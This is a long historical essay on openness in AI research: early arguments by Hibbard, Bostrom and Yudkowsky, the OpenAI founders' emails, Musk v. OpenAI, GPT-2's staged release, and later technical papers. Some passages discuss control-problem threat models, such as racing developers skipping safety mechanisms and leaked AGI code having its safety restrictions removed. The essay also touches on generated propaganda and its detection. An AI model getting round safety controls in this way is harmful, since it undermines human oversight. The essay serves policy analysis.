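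Hibbard expected a few large AIs rather than the many roughly equal ones OpenAI pictured, because an intelligent system earns money that pays for more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could supervise the owners of these AIs, and he asked how outsiders could know that Dr. Good is good if they can't inspect his work. His greatest fear was that companies would use AI to manipulate people subtly in conversation. He cited Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to conceal what its emissions software did.

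That is a fair question for Alexander, who had assumed that people could tell careful developers from careless ones. But Hibbard's answer is mostly an argument for inspection. An inspector could examine a company's code and how it uses its AI without publishing a design that competitors could copy, so Hibbard's concern about manipulation does not by itself require open source.

### Bostrom on a race with shared algorithms

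Bostrom's 2017 paper treated the subject much more thoroughly. Unless he specified otherwise, he used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical. He thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. His doubts were about openness in the period just before superintelligence, when humanity would face two problems. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good.

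Openness might bring advanced AI sooner, but Bostrom considered this effect fairly weak. Safety researchers would probably share their work in any case, so further openness would speed up other AI research more than theirs. But someone who cares mainly about people now alive may want superintelligence sooner if it could greatly reduce the death rate, since nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year.

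He gave much more weight to competition. When everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers differ mainly in how much computing power and data they have, so more of them can get close to the best system. In the 2013 race model, rivals learn about each other's capabilities, but under this kind of openness they also get each other's methods.

The leader in such a race risks losing its position if it stops. Bostrom gave an example in which part of the control mechanism depends on the details of the particular AI, so developers can finish it only after the rest of the system works. Designing, installing and testing that part takes six months. A team with a year's lead can do this work and still be ahead, but a competitor that skips it will probably overtake a team with only a month's lead. With more competitors, it is more likely that at least one will skip the work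 and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

The leader faces the same difficulty if safety makes the AI worse at its job. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Unlike a team in a close race, a team with a large lead could accept the slower speed for a while as it looked for a better method or negotiated with other developers.

Bostrom's six months is an illustration, not an estimate of how long the work would take. If developers can do nearly all of it in advance, a close race is much less dangerous. The argument also assumes that publishing would let competitors catch up. If the leader is ahead mainly because it owns more computers, it can publish its algorithms and remain ahead.

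Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to gain a decisive advantage through a critical breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power. Computers are widely distributed, anyone with money can buy them, and governments can control them to some extent. Breakthroughs come irregularly and may happen in one place. If openness spreads them, influence over advanced AI will more closely match the existing distribution of wealth and power. Bostrom noted that some people might prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory happened to succeed.

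Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that open research could help a small group make the final breakthrough, and a footnote to the 2017 paper illustrates this with a model. He supposed that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, which arrive independently at a rate *r* per researcher-year. A person who works for *y* years has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding any particular idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. A group of *n* people working together for the same time has a probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding each idea, so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the individual to find them all.

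If *ry* is 0.1, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely as one person to find a single missing idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. Secrecy therefore strongly favours large organisations, because a secret project has to find every idea itself. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. The model also matters only if enough hardware is already available for the final idea to be decisive.

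### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

Bostrom agreed with part of the founders' main argument, that openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI, but he was much less convinced that having many AIs would be safer. He argued that laboratories that share code will tend to build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw and fail together. Even if AIs restrain one another, they may not do so for the benefit of humans. He observed that competition among many humans did little to help the long-term prospects of the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

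He also questioned whether good people can always contain bad ones. If biotechnology made a devastating organism easy to create but very hard to defend against, every additional person with access would add to the danger. A majority of decent people wouldn't help much, because one bad person could be enough. Altman's argument therefore depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack, which may be true of some technologies but not others.

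Bostrom described how the future OpenAI's founders envisioned could work. Developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI could seize control alone or in a coalition, and the AIs would compete to serve people much as companies do. But he thought this arrangement might not last long without a state strong enough to enforce the law on all the AIs. OpenAI had not explained how such a state would come about.

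He did find benefits in openness. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because it is usually obvious when a system doesn't work. Outside critics might therefore do more for safety research than for capability research. Outsiders might also be more willing than the developer to work on safety, which benefits everyone. Openness about capabilities would give governments and the public more time to prepare, and a laboratory could disclose its capabilities without releasing any code. If openness led competitors to expect a share of the benefits even after losing, they would have less reason to rush.

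The best policy might also change over time. If advanced AI was still far away, anything published in 2017 would probably have spread to everybody by the time it mattered, so a project could publish at first and become secretive later. But Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory keeps that option, other people can't rely on its present openness as a commitment to share advanced AI.

### Yudkowsky's case for closure

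In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in reply to an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. One of the requirements he set out was research closure, an organisation's ability to keep its work within a trusted group and prevent its release by default. He described three levels of closure.

At the "token" level, everyone accepts that some colleagues want to keep code, architecture and certain ideas secret. A researcher can decline to publish a discovery, but this takes some personal sacrifice because someone always argues that another laboratory will publish a similar idea in six months. At the "improving" level, some members of the project understand why secrecy is necessary and work in a closed group with the leadership's approval. A project has "adequate" closure only when everyone in it understands and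 agrees with the need for secrecy, and restricted information goes only to those who need it. Merging an adequate project with an improving one would produce only an improving project.

Yudkowsky wanted such strict rules because he expected that, for at least a year, a project would have an AGI that it could not yet safely use to prevent others from building a destructive one. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safety restrictions and run it at full power. He thought that even leaked ideas and lessons about architecture might let a competitor build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. In his view, the board of an adequate project would not object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the disks should the board suddenly decide to open-source the system.

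This is the same problem as Bostrom's six-month one, but with a longer delay and much less doubt about the outcome. The figures of a year and a tenth were Yudkowsky's guesses, not derived from evidence. He recommended closure but did not predict that laboratories would adopt it, and he thought no existing project met his requirements.

Yudkowsky blamed Musk for making matters worse. He wrote that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had been trying to build a safe lead over everyone else until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". He did not name OpenAI in that sentence, though Musk had helped to found it on a promise of openness. The claim that Musk started the fad is hard to accept, because Google, Facebook and others were already publishing their research. At most, OpenAI strengthened an existing custom.

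The accusation of an arms race has more support. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 the next day. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or lose to DeepMind.

Yudkowsky also wrote that, as of December 2015, Musk apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI. That was a reasonable reading of the Levy interview, even though Altman, rather than Musk, had made the plainest promise. Yudkowsky could not have known that Musk had privately agreed to something different less than a month after the launch.

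### The January 2016 email

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives* wrote to Musk about interviews in which he and others at OpenAI had praised open-source AI. The writer warned that their approach might increase the risk to the world and linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

Sutskever summarised Alexander's argument accurately and did not dispute it: if a hard takeoff occurred and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware. He concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science",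 although sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever was describing what OpenAI ought to do, but because he was its research director, the email is also good evidence of what he expected it to do. OpenAI had publicly encouraged publication and Altman had promised to make everything available, but in private Sutskever promised to share the benefits and treated sharing the research as temporary. A company could keep that narrower promise while withholding its papers, code and weights, as long as people could still benefit from what it built.

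The founders had planned for some secrecy even before the launch. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity, and suggested mentioning the rule in researchers' contracts. Musk objected to other parts of the proposed structure but not to this one. The rule was roughly the process Alexander hoped the founders had, and it makes Altman's unqualified answer to Levy harder to explain.

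OpenAI's founders were willing to make some of their reservations about openness public. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The draft did not mention recruitment. Musk approved the wording, and OpenAI published a similar warning in its Charter in 2018.

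Sutskever had proposed publishing first and closing later, a policy Bostrom would go on to analyse, and Bostrom's criticism applies to Sutskever's proposal. A donor or new employee who took OpenAI's openness as a guarantee about advanced AI would have been mistaken, because Sutskever, its research director, already expected it to become less open. He gave safety as the reason for closing and did not mention profit or protecting a commercial lead.

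The recruitment clause also supports Bostrom's claim that researchers' wish to publish pushes employers towards openness. OpenAI needed to offer something besides money. By February 2016 its founding staff earned $275,000 plus stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Brockman reported that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, and he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple did not yet let its AI researchers publish, but Brockman did not give that as the reason. He was also competing with Apple for the same people, so his report is weak evidence at best. OpenAI's staff may also have cared more about its mission than about publishing.

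The founders at first agreed with Bostrom that ideas mattered more than computers. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that they couldn't build AI because they lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders had realised by early 2017 that AGI would need vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. This weakened the case for openness as they had understood it, because publishing helps a laboratory attract people with ideas but does much less to help it pay for a data centre.

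### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued the company in 2024. He alleged that it had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest corporate partner (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded on 5 March 2024 with a blog post that made the January 2016 exchange public. In December it published more emails along with its own timeline of the dispute (OpenAI, 2024), and others came out through the court case.

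In the March post, OpenAI argued that Musk had understood its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. The email supports this, though Musk's "Yup" is a short answer to a message that made several points. In the post's main text, OpenAI ended its quotation from the email just before the clause about recruitment. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quoted the passage with that clause the next day. The full sentence shows that Sutskever had a practical reason for publishing, which was recruitment, as well as a safety reason for stopping.

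The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, when it was mainly about money and control. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a non-profit into a commercial business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). If the court had accepted that argument, the founders' public statements would have mattered much less as a legal commitment to Musk.

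On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his claims, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk testified that he learned the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for the different claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

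Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis that follows the case to August 2026, reports that he had asked the judge to make the decision final so that he could appeal while his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continued. She had not yet done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached its charitable trust if they found that the claim was filed too late, so neither they nor the judge had decided whether the company broke its founding promises.

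## The first decisions to withhold, 2018–2019

In 2016, OpenAI's founders discussed publishing less, but mainly among themselves. By 2018 the discussion was public. That year 26 researchers suggested ways to withhold dangerous AI work, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less, and MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of a language model called GPT-2, which gave people who had argued for years about hypothetical systems a real case to discuss.

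### Proposals, a forecast and a policy

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, states and propagandists might use AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others came from universities and think tanks. The authors agreed that routinely publishing AI research helped the field, but pointed out that it also gave attackers better tools.

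The authors therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result or withhold it. People in computer security already did this, usually keeping quiet about a serious flaw in a program until the developer had a chance to fix it. AI researchers also withheld results occasionally, but mostly for reasons of intellectual property, such as the fear that a competitor would publish a follow-up first.

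Brundage and colleagues listed several arrangements worth studying. A laboratory could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, at least in sensitive areas such as digital security. It could share some results only with organisations that protected information well and met certain ethical standards. It could also let customers use a capability over a network without seeing how the system worked, as companies already did with image recognition. Brundage and colleagues called this "central access licensing" and wondered how long it could last once cheaper computing let more people build such systems themselves. Developers now do essentially the same thing with an API.

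The authors posed these as questions for research and did not propose a rule. They also worried that a company might cite the risk of misuse when its real concern was competition, so they wanted anyone who withheld work on safety grounds to explain publicly why.

The report also forecast that developers and regulators would impose more and more limits on access to powerful AI as its harmful uses became obvious. The authors doubted that restricting code could ever work completely, because some researchers would ignore the restrictions and well-funded attackers could steal the code.

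In April 2018, OpenAI made a similar forecast about itself in its Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow. The Charter said that OpenAI published most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". OpenAI also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter did not specify whether "traditional publishing" meant papers, code or trained models, and it did not mention competition or the cost of research as a reason to publish less. Because OpenAI would itself decide what to publish, the forecast was partly a statement of intent, and it warned readers that OpenAI's openness might not be permanent.

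MIRI went further in November with a policy that took effect immediately. Nate Soares, who led the institute, said its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about how to make an advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intended. Soares worried that such concepts might also help people build more powerful systems, and that nobody could tell beforehand which ones would. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the computer. Soares thought MIRI should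 spread any discoveries of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to how researchers arrived at machine learning. A discovery like that could make AI more powerful many years later.

Soares reported that this worry was also getting in the way of the work, because researchers shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. At MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group, they found they could think more freely. The new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence for this came from MIRI staff's reports about their own thinking, and Soares did not claim that his account should persuade anyone else to adopt the policy.

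He also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's results to the laboratory notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could not express it formally. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. MIRI also believed it was in a hurry, and writing up half-formed ideas for strangers took time.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and donors would see less of the work they funded. Outside researchers would get fewer useful ideas from MIRI and offer it less criticism, and keeping secrets would take effort. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier.

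MIRI's policy came close to the research closure that Yudkowsky had recommended in 2017. It applied to ideas, and it is very hard for outsiders to judge because only MIRI knew whether the results it withheld were dangerous, or any good. Few people had to change their plans because of the policy, since MIRI had no large models and no customers.

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of reasonable quality, the researchers used links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. GPT-2 had the same general design as OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, with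 more than ten times the parameters and training data.

The model beat previous records on several tests without being trained specifically for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score at least 92%. The model could also continue a passage in a similar style and stay coherent for a page or more. It sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as repeating itself or describing fires burning under water. On popular subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

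OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, the code for generating text, and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model, so other researchers could read how the full model worked but couldn't run it.

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months, and did not commit to ever releasing the full model. It settled on a staged release in May, when it published the next version and said it would release larger ones over time, studying the effects of each. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with researchers in AI and security.

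| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---:|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four versions, part of the training data, a first test of detection methods |
| August | 774 million | Technical report on the release, a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
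| November | 1.5 billion | Code, a program for detecting GPT-2's text, a description of the model's known biases |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It mentioned misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). These ordinary crimes and nuisances have little to do with the superintelligence that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

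OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results and release them. It thought that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did this at first and give everyone else time to think about the consequences. In May it explained that it was releasing the model in stages so that people could examine each version, discuss it and see what happened before the next one arrived.

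OpenAI was also testing a norm for publication. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less. It expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about publication, and it wanted to start the discussion with a real case. The people who signed the announcement included Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had all worked on the *Malicious Use* report, and Ilya Sutskever, who had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI would do well to become less open.

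It makes sense for a laboratory to practise withholding models before it has a truly dangerous one, since it may otherwise do it badly. But if it practises on a fairly weak model and the feared harm never appears, people may pay less attention the next time.

OpenAI described the trial as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, but the comparison is loose. When a security researcher delays publishing a flaw, the company responsible for the code has time to fix it. With GPT-2, nobody could issue a fix because the weakness was that people believe fluent writing. The delay could help only if researchers used it to build detectors, or if the public became more sceptical.

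### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. According to OpenAI's August update, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, while 83% judged real articles from the *New York Times* credible. To imitate a propaganda operation, the researchers had a person generate the samples and periodically pick some to show to readers.

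Selecting the best articles is a realistic way for a propagandist to work, but it means the survey tested the model and an editor together. The fear in February was about volume. An operation that produced thousands of articles without anyone choosing the good ones would probably be much less convincing, but the survey didn't measure how much less. It also didn't measure whether people who found an article credible changed their minds.

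For the final decision, on whether to release the full model, the Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of text from three versions of it. OpenAI reported in November that the version released in May, with 355 million parameters, scored 6.07 out of 10, the version released in August, with 774 million, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. The full model's gain of only 0.19 over the August version made OpenAI more inclined to release it. The August version had gained 0.65 over the May version, more than three times as much.

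The full model could still have been more harmful in ways that this score didn't measure. For example, it might have been easier to adapt, or its text might have needed less editing. OpenAI had listed ease of use and the role of people in producing the text among the factors it considered in May.

OpenAI built a detector by further training an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. It identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to use alone, and had estimated in August that a practical detector might need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

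To see why, suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 come from a language model, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of posts of each kind. It catches 95 of the 100 machine-written posts but also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time, it would wrongly flag about ten human-written posts, and about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written.

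The tests also suggested that detection would get harder. Text from larger models was more difficult to identify, and a detector worked less well if someone had changed how the model chose its words or fine-tuned it on new material. Publishing the detector helped researchers but also let propagandists test messages against it before sending them.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda. They fine-tuned versions of the model on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that they could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this text, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study did not show that any group had tried this, or that the propaganda would persuade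 anyone.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no case of anyone doing it. This is weak evidence about the full model, which the public could not yet get from OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and spammers would have no reason to disclose that they had used GPT-2. Still, the smallest version had been public for nine months and the 774-million-parameter version for more than two, and no serious misuse had come to light.

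### The replication at Brown University

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most kept their largest models private. Then two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and released the weights.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues used their replication to argue against OpenAI's policy. They wrote that withholding the model would work only if copying it were difficult and took specialised knowledge, but Gokaslan and Cohen were students who had not worked on language models before. They valued the computing, which Google donated, at about $50,000, and thought that someone willing to use slower equipment could spend much less.

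They began with the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They kept almost all of Grover's hyperparameters. To replace the withheld data, they built a dataset called OpenWebText. They collected the pages behind popular Reddit links, as OpenAI had, then removed duplicates, very short documents and anything that wasn't in English.

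The students then compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the test datasets, even though they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data. OpenAI later published a sample of that data, which showed that the students had thrown away short documents that OpenAI had kept.

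Similar perplexity is good evidence that the students had built something close to GPT-2, though it doesn't establish that the two models wrote equally convincing articles, which is what the Cornell surveys measured. OpenAI had noted in its August update that nobody had yet publicly released a model of this size. By publishing theirs, the students ended OpenAI's control over who could use such a model. The delay therefore lasted about six months in practice, although OpenAI's schedule ran to nine.

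The students had the help of OpenAI's paper, its tool for splitting text into units, Grover's code and settings, a public archive of Reddit posts and Google's computers. Their success mostly shows that withholding the weights and data delays replication only briefly when the ideas are public and someone else has published working code. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory that also withholds its methods, or about a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

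Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who worked alone, had a harder time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he praised Google's specialised chips and software but complained at length about confusing documentation and error messages. He finished a model and had planned to release it, but decided against it. The two students who worked together, with much the same technical means, came to the opposite conclusion about release.

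OpenWebText, the students' replacement for the dataset OpenAI had withheld, became a standard resource and remained in use after the dispute. By 2023 people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. This is difficult to test. Warning that a model is too risky to release does advertise how good it is, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for a job. But OpenAI also published the model's failures and acknowledged that others could copy it, which would be odd if it wanted to make the model look unique. It also gave its reasons publicly, as Brundage and colleagues had asked anyone who withholds work to do.

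The complaint about reproducibility is easier to substantiate, since OpenAI had withheld the data and the training code. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to reach the GPT-2 researchers about details of the model and its evaluation. In May OpenAI published part of its training data and about 250,000 output samples for each model and setting. This let outsiders study GPT-2's output but not retrain the model.

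Other critics objected that OpenAI had judged the risk by itself. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching and research group fast.ai the day after the announcement, agreed that analysing malicious use takes people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields. It set out a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

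OpenAI responded mainly by bringing in partners. Besides Cornell and the Middlebury Institute, it worked with the University of Oregon, which studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions. These researchers learned things OpenAI didn't know, but OpenAI had chosen them and still made the decision about each release.

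*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings, and outsiders could trust their audits more than those by partners the developer had picked. The proposal dealt only with access, so someone would still have to decide whether the developer could go ahead.

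OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, responded to the comparison with Photoshop, which had let people fake photographs but had not ruined public life. It argued that faking media had never been so easy, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to find out what was true. It concluded that before releasing a model, researchers had to consider how people would misuse it.

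Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding GPT-2 for safety hindered people trying to detect its writing, whom the delay was supposed to help. They cited the Grover researchers' finding that large language models were the best available tool for recognising text from such models, so anyone trying to detect GPT-2's writing would want GPT-2 itself. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it did so to make GPT-2's output easier to detect.

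### Was GPT-2 dangerous?

Releasing GPT-2's weights was probably not very dangerous. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* that the company had been nervous about releasing them because it didn't know how they would affect society, and that in retrospect the worry was "misplaced".

Altman had seven years of hindsight. In February 2019 nobody had released a model that wrote this well, and OpenAI could not have known how few people would misuse one. The later surveys also gave the fear some support, since people found edited GPT-2 articles almost as credible as real journalism. But OpenAI lacked evidence that a shortage of convincing text was holding back propagandists and spammers, who could already hire writers and would still have to get their messages in front of readers.

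Jack Clark, who signed the original announcement, looked back at it in 2024 (quoted in Willison 2024). He cautioned against justifying current policy with imagined future risks whose severity is hard to judge. He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. These positions are consistent, since someone who doubts predictions of harm has good reason to want better measurements of it.

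### Did the delay achieve anything?

The delay gave researchers several months to study models that most people didn't have. They produced the credibility surveys, the propaganda experiment and the detector. They could have done most of this work after an immediate release, but anyone with bad intentions would have had the full model at the same time.

OpenAI's staged release also had some influence on other developers. Hugging Face and the Grover researchers staged their releases too, and Hugging Face publicly discussed the ethics of its choice. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. These decisions are the best evidence of OpenAI's influence, without which full-sized models might have appeared before August.

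It is much harder to show that the delay protected anybody. OpenAI found no misuse of the smaller models, so there may have been little for the delay to prevent. The best detector of generated text was not accurate enough to use alone. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was completing its release schedule mainly to give the field an example of the whole process.

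Protection that depends on the cost of training is also temporary. Willison (2024) noted in May 2024 that a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. OpenAI never withheld that version, and the full one costs more to train, but few secrets protected by training costs last when prices fall that far. The delay is worthwhile only if people finish something useful before it ends.

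### Did the trial set a precedent?

OpenAI hoped that GPT-2 would be a useful test case for developers of more powerful models. Solaiman said in 2023 that some people still recommended staged release, but that there was no standard interval between stages. She thought that serious research on a model's effects usually took weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Developers don't always get that long. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by letting people use it on the company's own computers. It planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Leaks aren't inevitable, since OpenAI had kept the larger versions of GPT-2 from leaking for months while outside partners were using them. But a developer can keep to a release schedule only if it can keep the weights secure.

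OpenAI did not repeat the full sequence with its next models. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights, much like the central access licensing that the *Malicious Use* report had described. It released no other language model's weights for more than five years after the trial. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for an open language model, which he called "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

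OpenAI kept the practice of releasing its technology step by step. Altman credits GPT-2 with leading the company to "iterative deployment", in which people get access to each new level of AI capability and have time to adapt before the next. Gradual access works better with an API than with published weights, which OpenAI could not have recalled if an early version of GPT-2 had caused serious harm. Developers took gradual access further with the restricted releases of 2026.

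## How technical papers came to say less, 2020–2026

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but in May 2020 it disclosed more about how it had built that model than it had about GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) gives GPT-2's size and number of layers and describes how OpenAI collected its web pages. It omits the learning rate and the amount of computing used in training.

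In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described eight GPT-3 models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They listed the number and width of the layers, the batch size and the learning rate for each model, and trained each on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also reported that a bug in their filter had left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

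Outsiders could use figures like these to estimate how much computation a model took to train. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token, so GPT-3 needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 calculations. A competitor could then estimate the chips and budget required.

Brown and colleagues did not identify the books in their training data. They listed five sources, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60%, an expanded version of GPT-2's web pages 22%, and Wikipedia 3%. The rest, about 16%, came from two collections called Books1 and Books2, which the paper described only as "internet-based books corpora".

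### Investors and the API

OpenAI's finances changed between the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Its founders expected AGI to cost billions of dollars, so in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment and pay investors a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

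In June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, OpenAI offered access to the model through an API. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few customers had the hardware to run such a large model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. These were reasons to keep the weights private, but not to hide the method. Publishing the paper helped advertise the product, and hardly anyone who read it could afford to copy the model.

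But if another company learned enough from OpenAI's next paper to sell a similar model more cheaply, OpenAI would now lose customers, and its investors would expect it to prevent that. The founders had faced no such pressure when they promised openness in 2015.

### Results that rivals could use

Google and its sister company DeepMind were still publishing valuable results in 2022. That March, DeepMind reported on more than 400 models it had trained to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing. It concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. DeepMind's new model, Chinchilla, outperformed its earlier model Gopher with about the same computing and only 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many.

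Any competitor could apply this immediately. Training a model with *N* parameters on 20*N* tokens takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², calculations. Setting that equal to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 gives an *N* of about 51 billion. A developer with GPT-3's budget should have trained a model less than a third of the size on about a trillion tokens, and the smaller model would also have been cheaper to run for customers. In April, Google followed with a paper on PaLM that gave the model's size (540 billion parameters), its training data and the number of chips used to train it.

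OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited the Chinchilla paper as part of its evidence that language models improve predictably with more computing, and compared GPT-4's scores with those of Chinchilla and PaLM.

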